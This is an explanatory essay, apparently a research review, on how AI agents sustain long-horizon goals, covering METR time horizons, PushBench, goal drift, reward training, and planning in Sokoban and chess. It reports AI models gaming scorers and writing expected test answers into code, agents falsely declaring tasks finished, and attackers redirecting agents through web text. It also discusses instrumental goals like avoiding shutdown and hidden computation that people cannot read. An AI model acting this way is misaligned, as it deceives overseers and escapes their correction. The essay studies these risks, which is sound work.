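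A task list breaks the goal into items and puts the next one where the model can easily find it. But the agent may then pursue the items instead of the goal. For example, an agent asked to fix a failing test might reasonably list "Remove the tax from the checkout total", because that would make the test pass. If the test was out of date, the agent could tick off the item and go on to the next one even though customers would now pay too little, which isn't what the developer wanted.

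Several recent scaffolds try to limit this damage by keeping the state of the task in a more rigid form than free text. InfiAgent, described in *Work Agents* (2026), rebuilds the model's context from a stored snapshot of the task and a fixed number of recent actions. *StateM* proposes a shared runbook that contains the current state, the permitted next states, checks and recovery rules. *Beyond Memory* (2026) describes LongHorizon-Harness, in which one role sets a limited subtask, a second carries it out, and a third checks the result before any fact passes to the next round. In all three designs, the model no longer has to reconstruct the task's state from a long transcript.

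### How long a task agents can finish

The best-known measurements of agents on long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person needs an hour and another four, the task counts as two hours long. METR then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to its success rate. With $t$ for the human time, the curve has the form

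$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the agent should succeed half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes. If $\beta$ were 1, it would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person 80 minutes and on 20% of tasks that take 21 hours.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported that, on a revised set of 228 tasks, the 50% horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 since 2023 and every 89 since 2024. METR warns that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the set. The growth still surprised people who study it. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12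 hours, though the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because so few of the tasks were hard enough for it.

On 20 November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year.

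Models did less well on the tasks in the update that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for its own research, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did see improvement in designing evaluations, rating Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But there are too few tasks of this kind to say how fast models are improving.

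This difference matters for goals because an agent that can check its work can detect when it has gone off course. A coding agent can see from a failing test that it isn't finished. Someone looking for a promising research question gets no such signal, and may persist with a poor idea for weeks. METR had already found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when a program grades it.

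The AI companies' own figures suggest that ordinary work is harder for models than METR's tasks. OpenAI reported in November that its models did less well on jobs its employees gave them than on METR's original, easily checked tasks. Faisal also describes a calculation that the investor Ramez Naam made from internal Google DeepMind and OpenAI data. Naam put the horizon for an 80% success rate on real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave him estimates 33 and 41 times as high. The exact ratios deserve little weight because the tasks are of different kinds, but a gap that large is unlikely to be a measurement artifact.

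### What the horizon curve can show

Much of the uncertainty comes from how long the tasks take people. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Most of the human times in the November update are estimates too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for this uncertainty. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of five hours could really be about two hours or eleven. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. METR's evidence that agents are improving quickly is therefore much firmer than its estimate of any one model's horizon.

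Equal steps on the chart also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI and compared this with how long it took people. Tasks that took people longer were generally harder for AI, but difficulty hardly changed between two and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Difficulty might also level off, or rise sharply, among tasks that take weeks.

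The same study offers some support for METR. Nguyen and Fithian plotted a direct estimate of each model's ability, without converting it into human time, and the rescaled plot looked almost identical to METR's chart. METR's chart may therefore be a better measure of general ability at software tasks than of human time.

Success rates fall as tasks get longer. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this curve mixes different tasks, so it can't be used to infer that an agent gradually loses its way during a single run. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure in every hour and the other half a 50% risk. Then 30% of runs fail in the first hour, 24% of the remaining runs fail in the second, and 19% of those still going fail in the third. The agent seems to grow more reliable as it works, but the risk in each task stays the same. The overall failure rate falls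 because runs on hard tasks tend to fail earlier, so a growing share of the remaining runs are on easy tasks.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether failures come from random slips or depend on the task. If an agent succeeds in half of its runs on tasks of a certain length, it may have a 50% chance on every task, in which case two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. Or it may always solve half of the tasks and never solve the rest, in which case both runs will succeed 50% of the time. METR's data are closer to the second case. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, whereas about 60% would be expected if the runs were independent. Many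 failures therefore seem to depend on the particular task rather than on random slips, and an agent can fail at something it never learned to do while still pursuing the goal.

Zhao also tested whether a step gets harder when it belongs to a longer task. Zhao gave two open reasoning models the same problems at two lengths and scored only the first steps, which both versions shared. In all four experiments, accuracy on those steps was lower when the task had twice as many steps. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists of data in the prompt. Results on short tasks can therefore overstate how well a model will do the same work inside a long one.

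### Why a long horizon is not a lasting goal

METR says that a time horizon is not the length of time an agent can act on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, partly because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go where a person would build it up gradually. A two-hour task that takes a programmer many dependent steps may therefore take an agent only a few. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and treats the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark, not as measurements of a mechanism.

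METR tries to choose tasks that need some continuity. It would not count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Success at such a task is good evidence of goal pursuit in the behavioural sense.

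But the agent gets its goal from the instructions, and the score doesn't show whether that goal would persist after the run. To find out, researchers would have to run the same model in many sessions, with different instructions or none, and see whether it kept pursuing the same outcome.

A score also may not show which goal an agent pursued, because an agent can satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. METR checks its runs for this behavior, called reward hacking, and corrects the scores. An agent that works for hours to fool the scoring program may be as persistent as one that does the task, but it is pursuing a different goal.

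### Keeping on until the count is right

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, tested persistence more directly with a benchmark called PushBench. Its tasks consist of many easy pieces, so an agent that fails has probably not come up against something it cannot do. In the simpler kind, the agent searches a collection of software files for items of a certain type and submits them until it has found 10, 25, 50 or 100. A separate program, the verifier, decides which submissions are valid. If $D$ is the set of distinct items submitted so far and $V(x)$ is 1 when item $x$ is valid, the task is complete when

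$$|\{x \in D : V(x) = 1\}| \ge N$$

where $N$ is the target. Submitting the same item twice doesn't help, and neither does announcing that the job is done.

Cai and colleagues ran the same models with several kinds of scaffold. The standard one only carries out the model's requests. Another adds a completion check, which prevents the agent from stopping before it reaches the target. A third also records which items the agent has submitted and which pages of search results it has seen, removes duplicates, and moves on to the next unseen page if the model requests an old one. They also tried Letta/MemGPT, a general memory system not designed for the task. The table shows the percentage of 36 tasks that each combination of model and scaffold completed.

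| Model | Standard | Completion check | State tracking | General memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3 | 8 | 72 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31 | 33 | 72 | 44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31 | 47 | 69 | 72 |

With the standard scaffold, GPT-4.1 mini kept working, but 88% of its submissions were duplicates. Forcing it to continue made little difference because it lacked a reliable record of its progress. State tracking eliminated the duplicates and raised the average number of valid items from about six to 39.

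In the second kind of task, the agent has to inspect, correct and submit small pieces of work, such as a data file entry that needs repair. With the standard scaffold or the completion check, none of the three models finished a single task. With a scaffold that tracked which pieces were still open, GPT-4.1 mini finished 50% of the tasks, GPT-4.1 finished 29% and GPT-5.4 finished 25%. Oddly, the weakest model did best, but each model had only 24 tasks, so the gap between the highest and lowest scores is 12 successes versus six.

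Commercial products had the same trouble with larger tasks. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 completed many of the searches for 50 items, but for 100 items, each completed only three of nine tasks in every condition. Their results did not improve when the prompt included a checklist, which repeats the goal but doesn't establish how much of the work is done.

PushBench tests only goals that come with a number, and state tracking needs a verifier that responds while the agent is working. An agent looking for a good research question would have no counter to rely on. When the tracking scaffold replaces a repeated search with the next page, it also supplies a step that the model failed to produce, so some of the persistence in the fourth column of the table comes from ordinary code. Cai and colleagues report results with and without this help.

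### Pressure to change goals

An agent can also keep working hard while its goal changes. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this goal drift. They had four models manage a portfolio in a simulated stock market, with the goal of either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in it. For 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news and emails that favoured the other goal, such as employees' complaints about the fund's direction or a newspaper's praise for a competitor. None of these messages contained an instruction to change goals.

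Let $\phi$ be the share of the available money that an agent invests in stocks that suit its assigned goal. The drift score is the difference between a run without pressure and a run with it:

$$\text{drift} = \max(0,\ \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{pressure}})$$

If the share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the drift score is 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the goal, models told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and models told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A prompt that called the goal the agent's "one and only" and told it to ignore the alternative reduced drift in every case. With this kind of prompt, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

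Models gave up the goal of profit more readily than the goal of low emissions. Perhaps training had left them with a preference for low emissions that the prompt only partly overrode, which would be a small sign that a preference from training can outlast an instruction. Alternatively, the messages in favor of low emissions may have been more persuasive.

Some of this drift may not be a failure. A human fund manager who received a series of worried emails from clients might also change course, and the clients might be glad. A short statement of the goal doesn't rule this out, which would explain why stronger wording helped so much.

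The drift in another of their tests is harder to excuse. The agent was told to maximise profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions. Agents drifted more after longer profit phases, though the amount varied widely between agents. As with task lists, a means that fills most of the text starts to replace the goal. After an agent has bought oil shares for twenty quarters, its context contains twenty examples of buying them and one instruction to stop. Arike and colleagues found that drift went together with a growing tendency to continue patterns as the context got longer.

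Newer models resist pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested recent models in a similar trading simulation and found that they generally kept to the goal of maximising profit when someone tried to push them off it. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, their context contained both the instruction and a long record of that agent ignoring it, and they often continued in the same direction instead of correcting it.

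One would expect this if the network infers the current goal from all of the text, as Andreas's account of language models suggests. Sinha and colleagues found something similar in experiments where a history full of wrong answers made the next answer worse. This is a problem for systems in which a cheap model does the routine work and then hands over to a better one, because the better model also receives the cheap model's history.

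*Inherited Goal Drift* notes that an agent that never drifts might also resist people who want to correct it. Developers want agents to ignore a misleading newspaper article but obey a legitimate request to stop, and a single drift score does not distinguish being misled by the article from obeying the request.

### How much of the persistence is the model's

PushBench provides strong evidence that the scaffold matters. On its search tasks, keeping a few simple records helped more than using a much better model. With this state tracking, GPT-4.1 mini completed as many searches as GPT-5.4, and more than twice as many as GPT-5.4 did with the standard scaffold.

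In the general memory column, success rose from zero to 72% across the three rows although the memory system stayed the same, which suggests that the model made the difference. GPT-5.4 seems to have been able to select what to store and when to look it up, and so got the same benefit that GPT-4.1 mini could get only from a scaffold designed for the task. As models improve, they may do more of the tracking that scaffolds do now.

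In METR's data, too, an agent's horizon depends mostly on the model, at least among scaffolds that already work reasonably well. When METR changed the software it uses to run its tests, it measured five models on the same tasks with both the old and new systems. GPT-4o's estimated horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164, and the other three changed by less. Within the new system, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 270 minutes, 45 times as long as GPT-4o's. But both systems supply tools and a loop, and neither model could have done most of the tasks without them, so the comparison can't show how much the loop itself contributes.

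Finding out what the network contributes requires reading its activations. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to do this in the grid-world study where a model picked up a useless key. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves mostly fitted this map. After the model reasoned in writing, the probes recovered less about the overall layout and more about the next move.

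So the network represents where the goal is, and doesn't just continue a familiar sequence of moves. But information that a probe can read may play no part in choosing the move. The map was also in the prompt at every step, so the network could rebuild its representation of the grid each time and didn't need to keep one. This is some evidence of a goal inside a single pass, but the text still carried it from one step to the next.

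If an agent's goal is stored in text, anyone who can change the text can change the goal. A user can redirect the agent by editing one line of its notes, which makes it easier to correct than a person with firm ambitions. An attacker may be able to do the same by adding a sentence to a web page the agent will read. Developers can store the instruction where tools cannot overwrite it, or use rewards to train the model to resist distractions. Training puts some of the persistence into the weights, where users cannot read or edit it.

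## What reinforcement learning adds to next-token prediction

Reinforcement learning is usually the training that puts persistence into a language model's weights. It requires no new layers or loops. It differs from next-token training in where the training text comes from and how much each token counts.

### Two objectives

Next-token training looks for weights $\theta$ that give a high log-probability to existing text. Reinforcement learning looks for weights that lead to a high total reward:

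$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, the probabilities the system assigns to its possible actions, and $\tau$ is an episode, one complete attempt of at most $H$ steps. The reward at step $t$ is $r_t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The system generates these episodes itself, so changing its weights changes what happens in them.

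The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how much future rewards count. A reward $k$ steps away has a weight of $\gamma^k$, and the sum of these weights over an infinite future, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is called the effective horizon. It is 100 steps for a discount factor of 0.99 and 1,000 for 0.999. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but their weights keep shrinking. At 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value, and one 500 steps away counts for less than 1%.

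How far ahead a discount factor $\gamma$ reaches depends on what counts as a step. A factor of 0.99 covers about 100 steps, which is about a paragraph of text if each step is a token, but 100 commands if each step is a command. With $\gamma$ at 1, rewards are not discounted, and only the length of the episode limits how far ahead a payoff can lie.

### The same gradient with different weights

Many reinforcement learning methods adjust the policy with a policy gradient. For a language model, the action is the next token and the policy is the usual table of probabilities, so the two kinds of training change the weights in these directions:

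$$\text{next-token:} \quad \sum_t \nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

$$\text{policy gradient:} \quad \sum_t (G_t - v_t)\, \nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

$G_t$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ to the end of the episode, and $v_t$ is an estimate of $G_t$ made at step $t$. The advantage is $G_t - v_t$. Training weights each token the model generates by its advantage, which makes the token more likely if the episode went better than expected and less likely if it went worse. In next-token training, every token has a weight of one and comes from text that someone other than the model wrote.

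The logarithm comes from taking the gradient of the expected reward, which is the sum over possible episodes of each episode's probability times its reward. The gradient of a probability $p$ is $p\,\nabla \ln p$. The log-probability of an episode is the sum of two parts, one for the model's choices and one for the world's responses. The world's responses don't depend on the weights, so the gradient of that part is zero.

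When a test prints an error message, next-token training on the transcript would train the model to predict that message, but a policy gradient doesn't. Reward training encourages a model to anticipate its environment's responses only indirectly, because anticipating them helps it choose better actions.

### An early step that pays off at the end

Suppose an agent has to edit a website's settings file, and its reward is 1 if the site works at the end and 0 if it doesn't. At step one, the agent chooses whether to copy the file. At step two it makes the edit, and at step three it tests the site and restores the copy if necessary. Runs with a copy succeed 90% of the time and runs without one 50% of the time. At first the agent makes a copy in only 20% of runs, so its overall success rate is 58%.

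The agent gets no reward at the moment it makes the copy. But with a discount factor of 0.99, success two steps later is worth 0.98 at step one. The average success rate is 0.58, so the expected value at step one is 0.58 × 0.98, or 0.57. The first action gets a weight of 0.98 − 0.57 = 0.41 in a successful run and −0.57 in a failed one. Runs with a copy succeed 90% of the time, so copying gets an average weight of 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 0.57, or about 0.31, while skipping gets about −0.08. The agent therefore learns to make copies without being told that they are useful. Next-token training on records of people who make a copy 20% of the time would instead teach a model to make one 20% of the time.

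Half of the runs without a copy succeed, and each success makes the agent more likely to skip the copy, so it learns to make the copy only from the average over many runs. In a run of 1,000 steps, useful and useless steps get the same final reward, and the effect of any one step is much harder to detect. Chen and colleagues found this problem throughout the research on long-horizon agents. A single reward at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer, so researchers add signals for individual steps.

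### Learning from one's own actions

A model that has learned only from other people's actions can also make wrong inferences from its own. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with an example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The training data come from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so the expert's choice in these data always shows where the prize is.

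Now a model trained to predict the data has to choose a box without knowing what the expert knew. It picks one at random. Its own choice then looks to it like the expert's, so it predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although the true chance is 50%. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. To avoid it, the model would have to treat its choice as an intervention, which carries no information about what was already in the box:

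$$P(\text{prize in box 1} \mid \text{choose 1}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize in box 1} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{choose 1})) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The same mistake can outweigh evidence from the world. In another of their examples, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that treats its own choices as the expert's multiplies the odds that a machine is the best by six each time it plays that machine, because 60% is six times 10%. A loss divides those odds by only three, so they double even when the model plays the machine and loses.

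In two of the three runs Ortega and colleagues show, a model of this kind settled on a wrong machine. In one, it played the same machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. When they treated past choices as interventions, the model played the best machine in at least eight of the last ten rounds in all three runs.

A simulator infers a character's goal from the text so far, and in fiction this can be right. If a model has written that Ray lied about the gearbox, Ray is dishonest, because the story has no facts beyond its text. But a coding agent that writes "the bug is in the parser" before opening any files could be wrong, whereas the programmers who wrote such sentences in the training data had usually looked first.

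More recordings of experts don't solve the problem, because once the model departs from a recording, the rest of it shows what to do in a different situation. Another recording may begin with the action the model took, but it may come from an expert who had different information. To solve the problem, an expert would have to say what to do in the situation the model has created.

Reward training doesn't need the expert. The model acts on the information it has, and its reward depends on what is in the box. On the slot machines, a model that relied on its own choices as evidence would earn less than one that relied on the payouts, so training should favour the second. This could be one reason the reward-trained Qwen3 models kept their accuracy after a history of their own wrong answers, although Ortega and colleagues did not test a language model. They also expect the problem to be small when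 observations reveal most of what the expert knew, as error messages often do for a coding agent.

### Planning in Sokoban

A network can also learn to plan from rewards, without any built-in search. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The reward was 10 for finishing, 1 for each box pushed onto a target, −1 for each box pushed off one, and −0.01 for each move.

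Guez and colleagues compared a recurrent network with ordinary feedforward networks and with networks whose design imitates a planning method. The recurrent network, which did best, had three layers, ran them three times before each move and carried its internal state over to the next move. The table shows how many new puzzles each network solved after a billion training steps.

| Network | Type | Puzzles solved |
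|---|---|---|
| DRC | Recurrent | 99% |
| ResNet | Feedforward | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | Feedforward | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates future moves with a learned model | 84% |
| ATreeC | Imitates a search tree | 57% |
| Value iteration network | Imitates step-by-step planning | 56% |

Recurrence let the DRC do more than the ResNet, which had about 26 times as many parameters. The DRC also solved about 5% more of a harder set of puzzles when the researchers made it stand still for a few moves first. Extra time would not help a network that only reacted to the board, which suggests that the DRC was working something out during those moves.

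Guez and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.97, which gives an effective horizon of about 33 moves, although episodes lasted up to 120. At the start, a 10-point reward for finishing 100 moves later was worth only about 0.48 points. They accepted slightly lower peak performance in exchange for more stable training. Giving a point for each box also helped, because the first reward could come before the end of the episode.

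Better results after a pause are only indirect evidence of planning. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself in a similar DRC. They trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether the agent would later push a box off each square of the board, and in which direction. The predicted directions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes dropped a route that was blocked. Probes for a list of future moves, such as "left, left, up", did poorly, so the plan was a map of pushes across the board.

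They then changed the plan to see whether the agent would follow it. In puzzles with a short route and a long one, they altered the last layer's activations so that they represented the long route. The agent took that route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% after random changes of the same size. The same kind of change made the agent push a box along the long route in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% after random changes. This is a stricter test than reading a future word with a probe, and the plans cover much of an episode instead of a few words.

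Bush and colleagues also found preliminary signs of planning in a feedforward ResNet with 24 blocks. Probes predicted the boxes' routes best around layer 10 and the agent's route best around layer 16, so the network may first plan where the boxes should go and then how to get behind them. In two of the four puzzles they show, it had a working plan by layer 10. A network with no loops may therefore be able to refine a plan from one layer to the next, within the limits of its depth.

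### Look-ahead in chess

The clearest example of look-ahead in a transformer comes from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves in the program Leela Chess Zero. The network is a 15-layer feedforward transformer that treats the 64 squares as tokens. The full program also searches through possible moves, but the researchers switched the search off, so the network had to choose each move in one pass.

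In puzzles with one winning line, a probe could predict the player's move after next with 92% accuracy. Replacing the activations at the square where that later move would land lowered the probability of the correct first move by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. Doing the same at most other squares had far less effect. One attention head often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's. Setting a single attention weight in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million, had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles.

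Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this to the seventh move, counting both players' moves. The signal for the seventh move was weak, and Cruz thinks that move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead. The network also looked ahead along more than one line of play. When Cruz disrupted the squares that mattered for one line, the network often switched to the other.

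A network can find a good move internally and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which the middle layers had the right move but the final output was different. Most involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Look-ahead was working normally. Pushing the activations away from a preference for safe play recovered the solution in 71.7% of the puzzles.

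The chess network is weaker evidence for reward training than the Sokoban agents, which had no planner to copy. Sandmann and colleagues explain that Leela plays games against itself using search, and that the network learns to predict how much the search explored each move. This is the same type of loss as in next-token prediction, and the network is predicting a planner's output. So prediction can teach look-ahead when good planning produced the data.

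### Rewards for milestones

Language-model agents have the problem of distant rewards in an acute form. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a study from Google DeepMind, trained agents to carry out tasks on websites, such as finding an item on a to-do list and opening it. Gemini 2.5 Pro split each task into milestones. A second network, the critic, learned to estimate from the agent's actions and the current page how far it had got, as a number $P$ between 0 and 1. The reward at each step became

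$$r'_t = r_t + \alpha\,[P(s_{t+1}) - P(s_t)]$$

where $r_t$ is the ordinary reward for finishing, $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. If a task has three milestones, going from the first to the second raises $P$ from about 0.33 to 0.67 and earns a third of $\alpha$. Going back loses roughly the same amount, so an agent can't earn much by going round in circles.

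Like a plain policy gradient, the update adjusts the log-probability of each action according to its advantage, but it can also learn from old runs and penalises large departures from an earlier version of the model. The table gives the success rates of Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, on 165 tasks.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Before training on web tasks | 6.4% |
| Imitating demonstrations | 30.9% |
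| Then rewards for the outcome only (two methods) | 33.3% and 35.1% |
| Then rewards for milestones too | 43.0% |

Wang and colleagues' method beat the better outcome-only method by about eight points, or 13 tasks, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain. But when they removed the critic, success also levelled off at about 35%. Imitation added twice as many points as the rewards did.

The rewards mainly helped agents avoid getting stuck. About 33% of runs got stuck after imitation, often repeating the same actions, compared with about 21% after milestone training. A scaffold can provide some of the same help without training. When Gemini 2.5 Pro checked its progress against a list of milestones as it worked, its success rate rose from 23.0% to 32.1%.

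### Goals that nobody asked for

An instrumental goal is something a system pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Reward training routinely teaches such goals. The Sokoban agent learns to walk round to the far side of a box, even though it gets no reward for doing so and is penalized for every step. People who worry about AI are concerned with instrumental goals that would help with almost any task, such as acquiring more access or avoiding being switched off.

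The reward formula counts rewards only until the episode ends, which gives a reason to expect some of these and not others. Training will favour getting a second server if it speeds up the current job, but not if it would only help with next week's job, because getting it then adds no reward. A habit may still carry over to situations where it has no use, much as GPT-OSS-20B picked up the key when there was no door.

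To find out whether rewards cause this, researchers would have to train two copies of one base model, one with rewards and the other only on demonstrations. They would then compare the two on tasks where the model can gain extra access or avoid shutdown but doesn't need to do either. Comparing a new reasoning model with an old chatbot is not enough, because the new model may just be better at noticing that extra access would help. The cases in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote expected test answers into its code are similarly limited as evidence, because they lack a comparison with a matched model that had no reward training.

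The web study does have matched models, though it did not test for anything as serious as resisting shutdown. After reward training, agents more often declared a task finished at the wrong point, and for the milestone agent this rate rose to about 31%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the rewards, because success is rewarded so heavily that agents learn to declare a task finished without being sure. The model that judged success also often overlooked errors in the answer as long as the agent had reached the right page. This looks like a small case of what Christiano predicted, a tendency towards something correlated with reward. Part of the rise may occur simply because agents that no longer get stuck have more chances to stop at the wrong point.

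### Whether rewards create abilities or bring them out

Allen-Zhu thinks that later training mostly sharpens skills a language model already has, and Marks and colleagues suspect that it may teach little that is fundamentally new. The Sokoban agents show that rewards can create an ability from nothing, since they started from random weights and saw no examples, but they needed around a billion steps to master one puzzle game. Researchers disagree about whether rewards also create new abilities in language models, which already have many skills when this training begins and usually get far less practice at any one task.

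One way to test whether reinforcement learning has taught a model something new is to give the original model several attempts at each task. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight. If training raises its first-attempt success rate to 57%, it may only have become more reliable at something it could already do. A trained model that solves tasks the original fails in hundreds of attempts has probably learned something new.

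Wang and colleagues ran part of this test. With eight attempts per task, the agent trained with milestones was still 7.5 points ahead of one trained by the same method without them, so milestones seem to do more than make the agent succeed more consistently. But both agents had been trained with rewards, so the comparison can't show what either learned beyond what their starting model could already do.

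The two sides may also be closer than they seem. Suppose a task requires twenty unusual choices in a row, and a model makes each of them 20% of the time. The model can already make every choice, but it would complete the task only about once in 100 trillion attempts, so in practice it can't do the task. Training that rewards only the final outcome would never have a success to learn from. If there is a reward after each choice, training can make the choices common one at a time.

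Wang and colleagues acknowledge that milestones don't help an agent that never reaches the first one. A network with random weights would type random tokens and almost never open the right page, while Gemma completed 6.4% of the tasks before any training on them. This supports combining imitation with rewards, as Patel proposed to Sutton.

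## Which architectural features long-horizon goals need

Reward training changes a language model's weights but not its architecture, which some critics think is the obstacle to pursuing long-horizon goals. Between them, they call for five additions: state that lasts from one forward pass to the next, more serial computation, memory that outlasts the context window, weights that keep learning during use, and a world model with a search over actions.

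An agent can need one of these features without its network having to contain it, because the scaffold can supply it instead. An agent with no memory could not finish a month-long project, for example, but a text file might be all the memory it needs.

### State that outlasts a pass

An agent that acts over many steps needs information to carry over from one step to the next. Sometimes the environment holds this information. A thermostat needs no record of its past actions because the room's temperature reflects them, and a coding agent can see much of what it has already done in a half-repaired program. But an agent that has sent an email may see no change when it next looks at the screen, and without a record it might send the email again.

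LeCun's proposed agent has a short-term memory module that stores past states and how undesirable each was. A language model uses its text as memory, but a token can carry much less information than a vector inside the network. One token from a vocabulary of 151,936 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers can hold 32,768 bits. Designs such as T²MLR increase this capacity by passing a vector back into the network along with the token.

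An agent needs state to carry out a long task, but the network doesn't have to hold that state if a short description can capture it. When Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini solve the Towers of Hanoi, each call started from a short description of the puzzle, so nothing inside the network carried over from one move to the next.

Recurrence may help more when a state is hard to describe, such as how firmly a robot is gripping a wet glass. In Sokoban, though, a much larger feedforward network did almost as well as the recurrent one.

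### More computation before each token

LeCun and Andreas both object to the fixed number of steps in a forward pass. Chain of thought avoids this limit by having the model write down intermediate results, and three other designs avoid it without having the model write anything.

Recurrent layers replace attention with a vector that the network updates at each token, so the update at token 500 builds on the one at token 499. A looped transformer feeds its output back in as input several times before it produces a token, recomputing every position each time. Models that use continuous latent thought, such as Coconut, use their final vector as the next input instead of choosing a token.

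These designs differ greatly in opaque serial depth, the longest chain of operations that can run without passing through something a person can read. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $T$ the number of tokens and $D$ the size of the vectors, and $O$ means "at most some constant times". Brown-Cohen and colleagues derived all the bounds except the one for looped transformers, which follows from the same counting method. The last column leaves out the constants, so its values are useful only for comparing rows.

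| Design | Bound on opaque serial depth | With 50 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | $O(L(\log T + \log D))$ | 1,450 |
| Looped transformer, $R$ loops per token | $O(RL(\log T + \log D))$ | 14,500 for 10 loops |
| Continuous latent thought, $K$ thoughts | $O(KL(\log T + \log D))$ | 1.45 million for 1,000 thoughts |
| Recurrent layers | $O((L + T)\log D)$ | 1.6 million |
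| Lasting memory that people can't read | None | No limit |

Recurrent layers allow such long chains because they carry hidden state across the whole text without passing it through readable tokens. A model with these layers could write a harmless sentence while continuing a long calculation that doesn't appear in the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent designs for this reason. But the bounds are maximums, and a trained network may use very little of the available depth.

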